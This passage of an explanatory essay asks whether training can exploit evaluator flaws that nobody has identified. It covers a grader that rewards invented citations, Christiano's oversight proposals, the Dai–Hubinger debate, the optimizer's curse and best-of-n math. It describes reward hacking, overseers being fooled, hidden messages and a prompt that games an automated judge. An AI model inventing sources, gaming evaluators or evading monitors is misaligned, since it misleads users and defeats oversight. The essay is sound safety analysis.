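# Can optimization exploit a flaw that nobody has identified?

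## Why expect a flaw to be identified before it is exploited?

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their output and then adjusting the systems so that later output scores higher. The score is always an imperfect measure of what the developers want. When a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, researchers call it *reward hacking*. One hope for preventing it assumes that someone has to notice a mistake in the scoring before anyone can exploit it, so a supervisor who notices it just as early can fix it first. People who cheat often do notice a mistake before exploiting it. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true in training, where a mathematical procedure raises the score and there may be nobody who is cheating.

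### A grader that never looks sources up

An automatic grader for factual questions might give each written answer up to ten points for content, plus one point for citing a source. The bonus is reasonable, since people who cite sources tend to write better answers. But the grader only looks for text formatted like a citation and never checks that the source exists, so an answer worth six points for content scores seven whether its source is real or invented.

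The grader is an *evaluator*, meaning whatever assigns the score that an optimization process is set up to raise. An evaluator can also be a person, a suite of software tests or a trained model. The *overseer* is the person or system responsible for the evaluator, who can inspect, correct or stop the training. One person might do both jobs on a small project, but the distinction is still useful because the grader can keep making an error after the overseer knows about it.

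A *flaw* is a set of behaviours that the evaluator scores above their true value. If R(y) is the score for a behaviour y and U(y) is its true value on the same scale, then y belongs to a flaw when R(y) > U(y). Scoring a good answer too low is also an error, but nobody gains points from it. In the example, the flaw contains every possible answer that gets the bonus for a made-up source, including answers nobody has written yet, so it exists from the day the designers finish the program.

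An *exploit* is behaviour that gains score through a flaw, such as an answer that cites a nonexistent 1987 monograph. Exploiting a flaw means producing such answers regularly because they score well, so a single garbled reference that happens to score does not count. To *identify* a flaw is to represent, in a form that can guide reasoning, that the evaluator errs on certain behaviours. An engineer's note reading "the grader doesn't look sources up" would count, though the word also has weaker senses.

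A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its outputs. In the example, the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, and training changes those probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes some answers, the evaluator scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers that scored better than usual more probable and those that scored worse less probable. The process then repeats with new answers. In each round, the algorithm receives only a score for each answer, with no explanation of what earned it.

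Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates, which may be programs, circuit designs or settings for a neural network. It scores every candidate, discards the low scorers, and copies the high scorers with small random changes, sometimes combining parts of two candidates. The copies form the next generation, and the process repeats.

Gradient descent suits systems with a great many adjustable numbers, or parameters, which is what a neural network has. It starts from a measure of error called the loss, written L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. It works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

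θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the list of those sensitivities, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times. When the policy in reinforcement learning is a neural network, developers usually adjust it with gradient steps, so the methods overlap in practice.

A *selection process* is any procedure that keeps or strengthens whatever scores well. It differs from a *deliberate attacker*, an agent that looks for a flaw, understands it as a flaw and plans how to use it.

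### The ordering claim

The *ordering claim* is that someone or something must identify a flaw before anyone or anything can exploit it. If the claim is true, the overseer has an advantage, because identifying a flaw comes before exploiting it and is easier. This advantage is called the *asymmetry*. The argument has four steps.

1. An attacker must know of a flaw in order to use it.
2. Knowing of a flaw is easier than using it.
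3. An overseer who sees and understands what the attacker does can know of the flaw as early as the attacker.
4. So the overseer can repair the flaw, or refuse the action, before the attacker gains from it.

When the attacker is human, it is close to common sense to expect a flaw to be identified before it is exploited. Suppose a forger wants to pass counterfeit banknotes at a bank where the inspector feels the paper and studies the portrait but never holds a note up to the light. A forger who knows this habit can leave out the watermark, which is hard to fake. He has to learn of the habit first, perhaps by watching the counter for a few afternoons, but that takes little effort compared with getting plates, ink and the right paper and finding someone to pass the notes.

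Now suppose the inspector can see the forger's workshop and read his notebook. Weeks before making his first banknote, the forger writes that the inspector "never holds them up to the light." That line is enough for the inspector to act. He can repair the flaw by starting to hold notes up to the light, or he can keep his habits and refuse the action by turning this one man away.

A student who wants the grader's extra point is in a similar position. He has to realise that the grader doesn't look sources up, and once he has, inventing a source takes him ten seconds. Noticing the flaw is nearly all the work, so it is hardly true here that knowing of the flaw is easier than using it. An overseer reading over his shoulder can still stop him, provided there is some time between his having the idea and getting the point. The argument needs that interval, but it doesn't need a large difference in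 difficulty. A large difference, like the one the forger faces, makes the interval longer and the overseer's job easier.

Computer security gives some reason to think an overseer can know what an attacker knows. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* points out that hackers and security professionals both understand computer systems and their vulnerabilities, and that either group could use its knowledge to do the other's work. But defense is harder, because a defender has to find every vulnerability while an attacker needs only one. The argument therefore depends on the overseer being able to observe the attacker as well as having the same expertise. With expertise alone, the overseer would have to check every part of the system for flaws.

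### Approval-directed agents

The closest precursor to this argument is AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's work on how people might supervise capable machines. His 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a human named Hugh and an artificial agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which pursues an outcome by whatever actions lead to it and may end up working against its users if its goal is slightly wrong.

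Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so his decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two allows. Such an assistant is still useful to Hugh, mostly because the ratings are hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would have said after hours of thought, with powerful computers and a staff of helpers, so Hugh doesn't have to do that work himself. Hugh can also rate very small decisions. With a chess program, he might rate the choice of which lines to explore and let the final move follow from that, and the resulting system could play far better than he does. The arrangement can also grow, since Arthur may advise Hugh on becoming a better overseer or oversee a more powerful successor.

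Hugh will sometimes be wrong. Christiano acknowledges that Hugh may rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find that action and take it. Christiano proposes applying the same rule inside Arthur, so that Arthur also chooses his steps of reasoning by asking what Hugh would approve of. He argues that an agent built this way would not try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings.

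The reply makes most sense if we assume the ordering claim. If Arthur can reach an invented citation only through a thought like "look for things Hugh overrates", Hugh can disapprove of that thought, and Arthur never reaches the citation. But if Arthur could reach it by steps that each look innocent, disapproving of bad thoughts would not help.

Much therefore depends on Hugh's understanding of what Arthur is thinking, and an example in the same Arbital essay shows how ratings go wrong without it. Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates whichever action is in fact best 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives and takes an unacceptable 1 percent chance of disaster. Hugh can fix this by approving of the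 crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or by giving a very bad rating to a wrong crossing and a small penalty to excess caution. Christiano recommends both, and adds that both are easier if Hugh can see which possibilities Arthur is considering. Hugh might be able to see them if he has enough time and resources to study Arthur's thoughts, or if he approves only of internal changes that keep those thoughts comprehensible.

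At the time, Christiano made one exception, for a developer who searches through possible agents as black boxes, testing how each behaves while knowing little about what goes on inside. This search would give the developer only crude control, and an agent that maximized Hugh's reported approval in the tests might not do so elsewhere. Christiano found this worrying but unlikely. He later came to think that black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents after all, and made this setting his main priority. That was sensible, because a neural network trained by gradient descent looks much more like the black box than like Arthur, whose every step of thought is open to approval.

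### Informed oversight

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, which develops a problem Christiano posed, explains why it isn't enough for an overseer to be smarter than the system it oversees. In its setup, a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y), while B cares about the true value U(y). If B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A (roughly, A cannot predict which way B's estimate is off), then from A's point of view, raising B(y) amounts to raising U(y). B may still make mistakes, but they do no harm as long as A cannot tell where they are.

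While choosing y, A may have thoughts that B never has. Suppose A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands over part of its grid, and B wants to reward partial grids that belong to some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle faster than A, but most of B's solutions don't match A's fragment, so B cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to a solution. The same problem arises with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A can pick an input that begins with 111 and hand over the result, but B, however clever, cannot check from the result alone how the input began.

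Or suppose B wants cat pictures that carry no hidden messages but cannot detect them. Then B has to give every cat picture the same score, whether or not it contains a message. This is a flaw in the sense defined above, and making B more intelligent does not fix it.

The remedy Arbital considers is to let B see A's thought processes along with the output. This works well for the Sudoku, because A's working includes the completed grid and B can look at it. The cat picture is harder. A comment on the page points out that there is no short proof that a picture is clean, only a proof that it isn't, so B would have to follow how A made the picture. That requires B to understand something about A's mental architecture, and the page says a method that assumes less would be preferable.

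Christiano combined the two requirements in his writing on the security of reward functions, the rules that turn an agent's actions into scores. His first defence was to inspect an action before anyone carries it out. Some attacks get past inspection, either because the overseer doesn't recognise them or because merely looking at them does the damage. For those, his main hope was an overseer who is smarter than the agent and has some access to its thinking. A defender normally has to guard every point an attacker might choose, but an overseer who can watch the agent choose can concentrate on that point. Christiano planned to make the overseer more capable as the agent improved, by giving a human several copies of the current AI as assistants while training the next version.

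The inspector with the forger's notebook is in this position. The four-step form of the argument is a reconstruction, because Christiano does not set out the steps. He offered a conditional reason for hope, and neither he nor the Arbital page on informed oversight states as a general rule that identifying a flaw is easier than exploiting it and happens first.

### What a training process would have to be like

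All of this assumes an attacker with thoughts to watch, but in training the attacker may be very simple. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* discusses a main system that learns from a helper model's feedback, and says the "adversary" might in practice be a relatively stupid optimization process such as stochastic gradient descent. This is the common form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data.

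The ordering claim covers such a process only if, before training makes certain behaviours regular, something in the process, most plausibly the policy, represents that the evaluator errs on them. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who debated these proposals with Christiano, doubted that training has to work like that. The exploit must also depend on the representation. If the policy would have learned the same behaviour without it, finding the representation and objecting to it would not prevent the exploit.

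The overseer would also need to read and understand the policy's representation of the flaw, whether in its written reasoning or in the network's internal workings, early enough to act on it. In the grader's case, the policy would have to represent somewhere that nobody looks up the sources, and the overseer would have to find this in time to add a catalogue search before the policy routinely made up sources.

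## What is the objection from training?

Christiano placed his hope in a smart overseer who can watch the agent think, and Dai questioned this in 2019 in the comments on Christiano's essay. In Dai's example, the agent thinks about some subject X that has nothing to do with attacking the overseer, but thinking about X happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. The agent thinks about X only because training strengthens whatever earns a high score, and thinking about X earns a very high one. Even an overseer who reads the agent's every thought will find no plan of attack, because the agent never forms one.

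With the citation grader, a policy answering a question about medieval shipping might recall that serious answers tend to mention a monograph, that such books have titles of a certain kind, and that many came out in the 1980s. It then writes down a plausible title. The answer scores seven instead of six, so the learning algorithm makes that way of thinking a little more probable. After many rounds, the policy invents a source for almost every answer. It can learn to do this by thinking only about ships and books, without ever considering that nobody looks the sources up.

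Dai's objection denies step 1 of the ordering argument, that an attacker must know of a flaw in order to use it. Step 3 can then be true but useless, because an overseer who knows everything the policy knows learns nothing about the flaw if the policy doesn't know about it. Treating the training process as the attacker and reading its records doesn't help, because those records contain answers and scores that the overseer already has, and the scores don't show which of them were undeserved.

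None of this changes the case of the forger, and watching a policy plan is as useful as before when the policy does plan its exploit. Dai also raised only a possibility, phrased as a question, and didn't point to a system that had behaved this way. One possible case is enough to refute the rule that someone must identify a flaw before it can be exploited. But it doesn't show how often training exploits flaws that nobody has identified, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

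Dai also suggested describing the problem in terms of outer and inner alignment, though he warned that he might be misusing the terms. *Outer alignment* means choosing a score that rewards what the developers want. *Inner alignment* means getting a policy that pursues what the score rewards, rather than some other goal it picked up in training. Watching an agent's thoughts for signs of attack is mostly a defence against inner failures. In Dai's case, the policy has no hostile goal, and the fault is in the score.

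### Looking for attacks in earlier versions

The fullest reply came from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who agreed that the concern was real. He assumed iterated amplification, Christiano's plan in which copies of the current AI assist a human overseer. Hubinger writes M for the model in training and Amp(M) for the overseer, meaning the human together with the copies of M. Training produces a series of versions M₁, M₂, M₃, …, and he wanted the overseer to use that history.

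Suppose an attack of Dai's kind needs at least r training steps to develop. When training reaches version M₍ᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁₎, the overseer Amp(Mᵢ), which is built from Mᵢ, checks every version after Mᵢ for developing attacks. For example, if r is 100, the overseer built from M₀ checks M₁ to M₉₉ when training reaches M₉₉, one step before an attack could be complete. If it finds an attack developing, the developers go back to the version just before the attack began to develop and retrain from there with a correction.

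Dai was puzzled by r because a slower attack ought to make the overseer's job easier, but here it means more versions to inspect. Hubinger answered that the overseer could use binary search, checking the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about ten checks for a thousand versions. But the overseer still has to know what to check for. Dai had also asked what "look for any attacks" consists of, and how anyone would know that the inspection catches every attack, or at least flags it as suspicious, without raising so many false alarms that the finished system can't compete with others. Hubinger said that this was the hard part and still a very open question.

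This is a big concession, because the argument relied mainly on the inspection. In the grader's case, an inspector going through the versions would see the share of answers with citations rise from perhaps one in five to nearly all. The developers added the bonus to get more citations, so the trend looks like success until somebody checks whether the books exist. If anybody had thought of that, the grader would probably be checking already.

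The history is still useful because it shows the inspector which habits grew fastest. A sudden increase in the use of monographs from the 1980s, for example, is a reasonable place to start looking, but he has to work out for himself what is wrong with them.

### An overseer that knows what the model knows

Hubinger saw that his plan needs an overseer that isn't too easy to fool. If the model can arrive, through steps that all look acceptable, at a strategy that leaves Amp(M) confident that nothing is wrong, the inspection fails. He had some reasons to think developers could avoid this. The overseer doesn't always have to reach a confident judgment about a model, because when it is unsure, the developers can retrain the model to be more transparent. And many natural attacks depend on the model having information that its overseer lacks, so they should fail against Amp(M), which is meant to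 have all the information that M has.

Dai replied that ruling out one class of attacks doesn't help much. To make a strong argument, someone would have to list every possible class and show how the overseer catches each one. Hubinger agreed, and was optimistic that researchers could do this if they better understood what transparent optimization looks like. The overseer could then approve only models it can verify are being transparent to it.

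That would be a good defence against a model with something to hide, but Dai's agent thinks about X openly. Being unsure doesn't help either, because nobody is unsure about the extra point that the grader mistakenly gives to every answer with a source. Hubinger's test would catch the invented monograph only if "transparent" meant that the overseer understands why the model's thoughts score well, and not merely what the thoughts are, which is much harder to verify.

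### A dumb process with a lot of compute

Hubinger also expected the training process to be much dumber than the model, so he thought the most worrying attacks would come from the model. But he thought a model might influence how training changes it, so that its own attack looked like a product of training. To prevent this, he hoped to keep the model "myopic", meaning that it wouldn't consider such plans.

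Dai pointed out that a dumb process with far more compute could optimize harder than the model does. It would take longer to find each attack, but given enough compute it would eventually find them all. He also expected the process to get smarter as training methods improve. Christiano's scheme would have to use those better methods, because its purpose is to stay competitive with other ways of building AI. Early in the scheme, the model and the overseer are both weak enough that even a moderately smart training process could outdo them. For that stage, Hubinger relied on humans with good interpretability tools, which help them work out what a network computes internally.

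Intelligence is probably the wrong thing to compare. An attacker's stupidity is reassuring when the attack requires insight, but the attack Dai described requires only a large number of trials, which enough compute makes possible. Hubinger took back the word "dumb" during the exchange.

Seven years later, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) reported that reward hacking had become worse and more sophisticated as developers scaled up reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, as Dai's remark about compute would suggest. But scaling up also produces cleverer models, so the trend alone doesn't show whether Dai or Hubinger was right. The essay's main example, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, fits Hubinger's expectation better, since breaking into a company's systems generally takes some planning.

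Dai discussed the difference between the model and the training process in another exchange. A commenter described an agent that searches all possible plans for one that serves a malicious goal and also looks good to the overseer. Dai thought more training might remove the malicious goal. A similar agent that cared a little more about looking good and a little less about the malicious goal would get higher ratings, so training would keep moving the agent in that direction until the goal disappeared. The commenter doubted that reinforcement learning is that reliable in practice.

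Even if Dai was right that training would remove the deliberate attacker, the overseer wouldn't be safe, because the remaining agent would care only about looking good. Dai expected that optimizing too hard for looking good would reliably trigger problems in the evaluation, such as bugs in the overseer's code or situations too different from those it was prepared for.

### Slow and continuous

After dropping "dumb", Hubinger relied on the pace of training. If training changes the model slowly and continuously, there is always a slightly earlier version whose amplified form can oversee the current one. The overseer also has more time to catch an attack that develops slowly.

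Dai wasn't sure that training would stay slow. He argued that people can sometimes improve a thing without a long series of small changes, so there must be algorithms that can do the same, and either researchers or machine learning itself might produce one. He imagined ordinary gradient descent with added pattern recognizers that would detect where a series of steps was heading and jump directly there. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods weren't smooth.

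Neither of them had measurements of how gradually exploits spread. If Hubinger is right that they spread slowly, developers have more time, and more people could come across a fake citation by chance. But the extra time doesn't give developers the idea to check citations against a library catalogue, and without that idea they may spend a year believing that the answers have become well sourced.

### Imitation and reinforcement

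Late in the exchange, it turned out that the two had been talking about different kinds of training. Hubinger was assuming that the model learns its answers by imitation, with training reducing the average difference between its answers and the overseer's:

L = Eₓ[‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖]

Here x is a question, M(x) is the model's answer, Amp(M)(x) is the overseer's answer, and Eₓ is the average over questions. A separate training signal would push the model to be transparent. Dai had in mind reinforcement learning for the answers as well. He thought this was what Christiano and Ought, a research organisation working on related ideas, planned to do.

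Under imitation, training moves the policy towards the answer the overseer would have given. If the overseer cites real books, the policy may still invent a monograph by copying the overseer badly, but it gets no extra point for doing so. Under reinforcement learning, the invented monograph does earn an extra point, which makes such inventions more common.

Dai said that imitation would make him a lot more optimistic, and concluded that Hubinger had been answering an easier problem than the one Dai had posed. Hubinger mostly agreed, and added that he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. He still saw some use for a separate transparency check under reinforcement learning. A high score shows that the overseer likes the model's answers, but this might be because the model is tricking it. Inspecting the model's internals could rule that out. One version would make transparency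 a requirement instead of adding it to the model's score. Hubinger thought this might help a little, but he didn't recommend it, partly because he doubted it would prevent much gaming.

Even if imitation is much safer, it may not be practical to use it for everything. Christiano wrote in a related thread that he didn't see how a system trained by imitation could stay competitive, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Another commenter suggested that when compute is limited, it may be much easier to find an action the overseer approves of than to imitate the overseer directly.

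### When the overseer runs the search

The same discussions produced an example with no trained agent. It began with Christiano's story about a user who wants an AI to protect him from attack and gives it a high reward whenever it looks as though nobody attacked him. The AI searches for actions that will make him believe this, and ends up disabling his means of detecting an attack. The AI in this story is a deliberate attacker, and an overseer who read its thoughts would find something to object to.

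Dai had asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action he doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that isn't allowed to use them will lose out to agents that are. So the overseer will sometimes have to approve of an action because similar ones have worked before. Christiano admitted that this brings back the danger, even for an approval-directed agent like Arthur.

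In that case, Dai said, the danger exists even when the overseer makes all the decisions himself. Suppose he has an imperfect detector of network attacks and tries many measures to protect his network. One of them happens to make the detector miss real attacks, so he concludes that the measure works and uses it much more. For example, he might change a setting in a way that stops half the traffic records from reaching the detector. Alarms fall from ten a week to none, and he makes the same change on every machine he owns.

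Nobody here wants to fool the detector. Dai, who is both the overseer and the one choosing the actions, sincerely wants a safe network and would be dismayed to learn what he had done. An overseer with complete access to his thoughts would see that he was trying to secure his network. Yet he repeats a measure because it scores well through a flaw, and exploiting a flaw requires nothing more.

Christiano had already conceded part of this. He had argued that an overseer who makes sophisticated decisions himself understands why they work, but he made exceptions for lucky finds and for an overseer who runs a very powerful search. In the second case, he wrote, "really powerful searches are scary for the same reason."

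Christiano went further in reply to a commenter who imagined showing every possible action to a simulated copy of Hugh and taking the one he rated highest. The commenter expected this to find an action that brainwashes Hugh into approving. Christiano answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions, but he granted that even with a dumb process, a search that goes far enough will still find actions that Hugh misjudges. This is very close to Dai's objection. A smarter Hugh makes fewer mistakes, but the search still keeps whatever he rates highest, which could easily be an action he badly overrates.

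Dai still thought a search by the overseer was probably safer than one by the training process. The overseer knows the situation at hand, so he can decide how many candidates to test and avoid the kinds that might trigger a flaw. The designer of a training process has to choose the safeguards in advance and apply them in every situation.

Christiano's bigger concern was that developers will have to fix the flaws anyway, because trying many actions and taking the best-scoring one is too useful to give up once a system is in use. He thought it might help to keep the policy close to an imitation of the overseer, or to use something like a quantilizer, which picks at random among the better actions instead of taking the top one. He mostly hoped to solve the problem with *security amplification*, a way of making the overseer harder to fool. But he said this would remove only the weaknesses that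 come from the human, not those that the learning process introduces.

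## How can a training process use a flaw that nobody has noticed?

The overseer in Dai's network example ended up exploiting his own detector using only a list of measures and a weekly count of alarms. Training processes can exploit a flaw using similar information. Some use only a ranking of outputs, while others measure how the score would respond to every small change in an output.

### Picking whatever looks best

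An overrated option can win even in a single choice, without any training. Suppose someone has to choose among 100 equally good options using only estimates, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of one. If they pick the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average.

Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for choices among fewer options, which are 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. None of the estimates is biased, so nobody can say beforehand which option will look too good, but the chooser nearly always picks one that does.

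Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the chooser should never expect to be pleasantly surprised, whatever shape the errors have. Write R for the estimate and U for the true value. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and t the one that is truly best. Then

R(w) − U(w) ≥ R(w) − U(t) ≥ R(t) − U(t)

The left inequality holds because t is at least as good as w, and the right one holds because w has the higher estimate. The last expression averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and their errors don't affect which option is truly best. So the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

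Equally good options are the worst case, because then only the errors determine which one is chosen. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an average overestimate of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, where the chooser picks the best one 73 percent of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.) The curse also weakens when the errors rise and fall together. If two equally good options each have an even chance of looking too good, and the errors are independent, at least one looks too good 75 percent of the time. If the errors always match, the chance falls to 50 percent and the chooser no longer overestimates on average.

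An exploit has to recur because it scores well, so a single unlucky choice is not yet an exploit. If the errors are different each time, as they might be when a tired human grader's mood changes, the winner of one round has no advantage in the next. But a program that always gives the same text the same score repeats its errors, so the same overrated option keeps winning. The chooser sees only 100 scores and can't tell from them what is error and what is value. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with prior expectations, which removes the optimizer's curse if those expectations are right. A chooser who does this knows that the top option is probably overrated, but still doesn't know what the evaluator got wrong about it.

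### Keeping the best of many answers

Developers can choose among a language model's outputs in the same way. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy's honest answers cite nothing and are all equally good, but one answer in a thousand invents a source. The behaviour's *base rate*, its probability before optimization begins, is then 0.001. The bonus makes every answer with an invented source score higher than every honest answer, so best-of-n keeps a fake whenever it draws at least one. The probability of drawing one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 percent for ten draws, 9.5 percent for a hundred and 63 percent for a thousand.

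Researchers usually measure how far a method has moved a policy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, they take the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs of the new policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. To see where this comes from, line up all possible outputs by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. It follows that best-of-n makes an output at percentile u about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. At the very top this factor is n, which accounts for log n. The winner usually falls a little short of the top, and averaging over where it lands takes off (n − 1)/n.

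Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. For example, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when no two outputs tie and each output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one. It overestimates the divergence in the citation example because the honest answers all tie.

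| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping a fake | Actual divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.34 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.71 | 5.91 |

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable as it was before selection. With ten draws, the fake citation can therefore rise from one answer in a thousand to at most one in a hundred. But the same limit applies to good behaviour, and with a thousand draws it no longer rules out a fake citation in every answer.

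The selection program only has to find the highest of n scores, and can then discard them all. Selection doesn't change the policy, which will still invent a source in one answer in a thousand on the next question. The exploit exists only in the combination of policy, evaluator and repeated sampling, so an overseer who examined the policy alone would find very little.

### Strengthening what scored well

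Training changes the policy, so that each round starts from the results of the last. The simplest model of this is repeated reweighting, which multiplies every output's probability by a factor that depends on its score and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one:

p_new(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(η · R(y))

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and η sets the strength of each round. If η = 1 and the citation bonus adds 0.4 to an answer's score, each round multiplies the odds of a fake against an honest answer by exp(0.4), or about 1.49. Those odds start at 1 to 999, so fakes make up 47 percent of all answers after 17 rounds and 57 percent after 18.

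The multiplier is the same in the first round as in the seventeenth, so there is no moment at which the process has to discover anything. A real improvement that was equally rare and worth the same 0.4 points would spread at exactly the same speed. (How long the exploit stays rare matters a great deal to an overseer who hopes to notice it in time.)

This is cruder than real training, but it is close to what developers ask for when they train a policy to score well without moving too far from where it began. As Beirami and colleagues note, the policy that maximizes average score minus β times its divergence from the original policy is the original reweighted by exp(R(y)/β). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same formula with a strength λ in place of 1/β. Since k rounds of reweighting at rate η give λ = kη, a smaller penalty is equivalent to more rounds.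 In the citation example, β has to stay above about 0.058 to keep fakes below half of all answers, and a developer who hasn't noticed the flaw has no reason to choose β with that limit in mind.

### The policy-gradient update

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to reweight them one by one. Reinforcement learning works from a small sample of them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a short book on training language models, sets out the basic policy-gradient methods. One of the oldest is called REINFORCE, and for a single answer its update is

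Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

In this formula, x is the question, y is the answer the policy produced, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives that answer. The last factor, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. Computing it requires the policy and the answer, but nothing from the evaluator. r is the score, b is a baseline, often the average score of several answers to the same question, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The update makes the answer more probable if r is above b and less probable if r is below b.

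Suppose the policy writes four answers about medieval shipping. The grader gives three of them a 6 and the fourth a 7 because it cites an invented monograph. The average is 6.25, so the fourth answer gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Lambert explains that methods that don't train a second network to estimate values apply the same number to every token, or piece of text, in an answer. Training therefore makes the fourth answer's opening sentence, facts about ships and layout more likely, along with the invented citation.

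One such update does not separate the part of the answer that earned the point from the rest. Over thousands of questions, though, the same opening sentences appear in both high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so the changes to their probability roughly cancel. Invented sources appear mostly in high-scoring answers, so they become more likely over many updates. Training can therefore reinforce whatever raises the score without anyone asking why it does.

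The evaluator affects the update only through the score r. If the grader had checked a library catalogue, found a real book and awarded the same seven points, the update for that text would have been identical. The answer y may still include a reason, such as a sentence in the language model's working saying that nobody looks sources up. Training would then make that sentence more likely too, but the update works just as well without it.

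Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of ways to fine-tune models with fewer resources, estimates how little information a model gets from the score. Written examples provide information roughly in proportion to their length, whereas a policy-gradient method provides a roughly fixed amount per attempt, regardless of length. One of the study's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, or about 40 kilobytes, for the whole run. This leaves little room for a description of what the evaluator gets wrong, but it is more than enough for the model to learn a habit that exploits the error, such as citing monographs.

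However, such estimates don't show how much a policy can change. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that if information per token determined how well a training method works, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers should easily beat reinforcement learning, but in practice it does worse. A few bits can have a large effect if they only select among things the model can already do.

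### Mutation and selection

Evolutionary search needs even less, because it never computes a direction for the change. Suppose the candidates are small programs that write answers, and a random mutation makes one of them end every answer with a name and a year in brackets. Its answers score seven, while those of the other programs score six, so it leaves more copies. If the number of copies is proportional to exp(η · R), its share of the population grows exactly as in the reweighting formula.

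Mutation adds behaviours that the first population didn't contain, and it can also build an exploit in stages. Suppose the grader's full bonus requires both a name and a year, and each arises by mutation in one copy out of a thousand. Both will arise together in about one copy out of a million. But if the grader gives half a point for a name alone, programs that add names take over first, and then one in a thousand of their copies gains the year. The result can look planned, although each stage spread only because it scored better than the one before.

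Wahi describes a case from a system in commercial use, where the candidates were versions of a prompt, the standing instructions to a language model. One mutation raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge was more likely to approve. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job. Wahi also mentions subagents that proposed changes, and one of them may have deliberately learned which wording the judge approved, so the case isn't clean evidence of blind search. But the rule for keeping a mutation depends only on the pass rate, so it would have kept the same wording if a random process had produced it.

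### Following the evaluator's slopes

All of these methods treat the evaluator as a box that returns a number. Developers can get much more out of an evaluator that is itself a neural network, provided that the outputs are continuous quantities, such as the brightness of pixels. They can then run gradient descent through the evaluator and into the policy. The chain rule of calculus splits the calculation in two:

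∇θ R(y) = (∂y/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇y R(y)

The factor ∂y/∂θ describes how the output changes when the policy's parameters change. The other factor, ∇y R(y), is the evaluator's slope, which gives the change in score for a small change to each part of the output. For an image with a million pixels, one evaluation gives a million numbers, while reinforcement learning would get only one. The process can use the slope to find a change that raises the score, so it doesn't have to find one by chance.

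This is a lot of information about the evaluator, but none of it separates merit from error. Write e(y) = R(y) − U(y) for the amount by which the evaluator overrates an output. Then

∇y R(y) = ∇y U(y) + ∇y e(y)

and the process has access only to the sum. Suppose the score rises by three points for each unit of brightness. Brighter images may really be that much better, or the evaluator may simply overrate bright images, or some of each. Separating the two would require the true value U, and developers who could calculate U would train on it directly. Whether reading slopes amounts to identifying a flaw depends on how much the word requires, but this is the nearest that any of these methods comes to it.

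Slopes describe only small changes, so gradient descent can miss a large flaw if the score dips on the way there. It also wouldn't work with the current citation grader, which adds a whole point when text matches a pattern and nothing for a near miss. To use gradient descent, developers would have to replace the grader with a trained model that had learned to associate citations with good answers, and find a way to treat words as continuous quantities.

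### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi's paper compares three ways of raising a score: adjusting a model's weights (its parameters), selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. Each begins with the same base policy and has a budget, such as a number of samples or a length of text, which limits the policies it can reach. For any policy π, Wahi defines the gap between average score and average true value:

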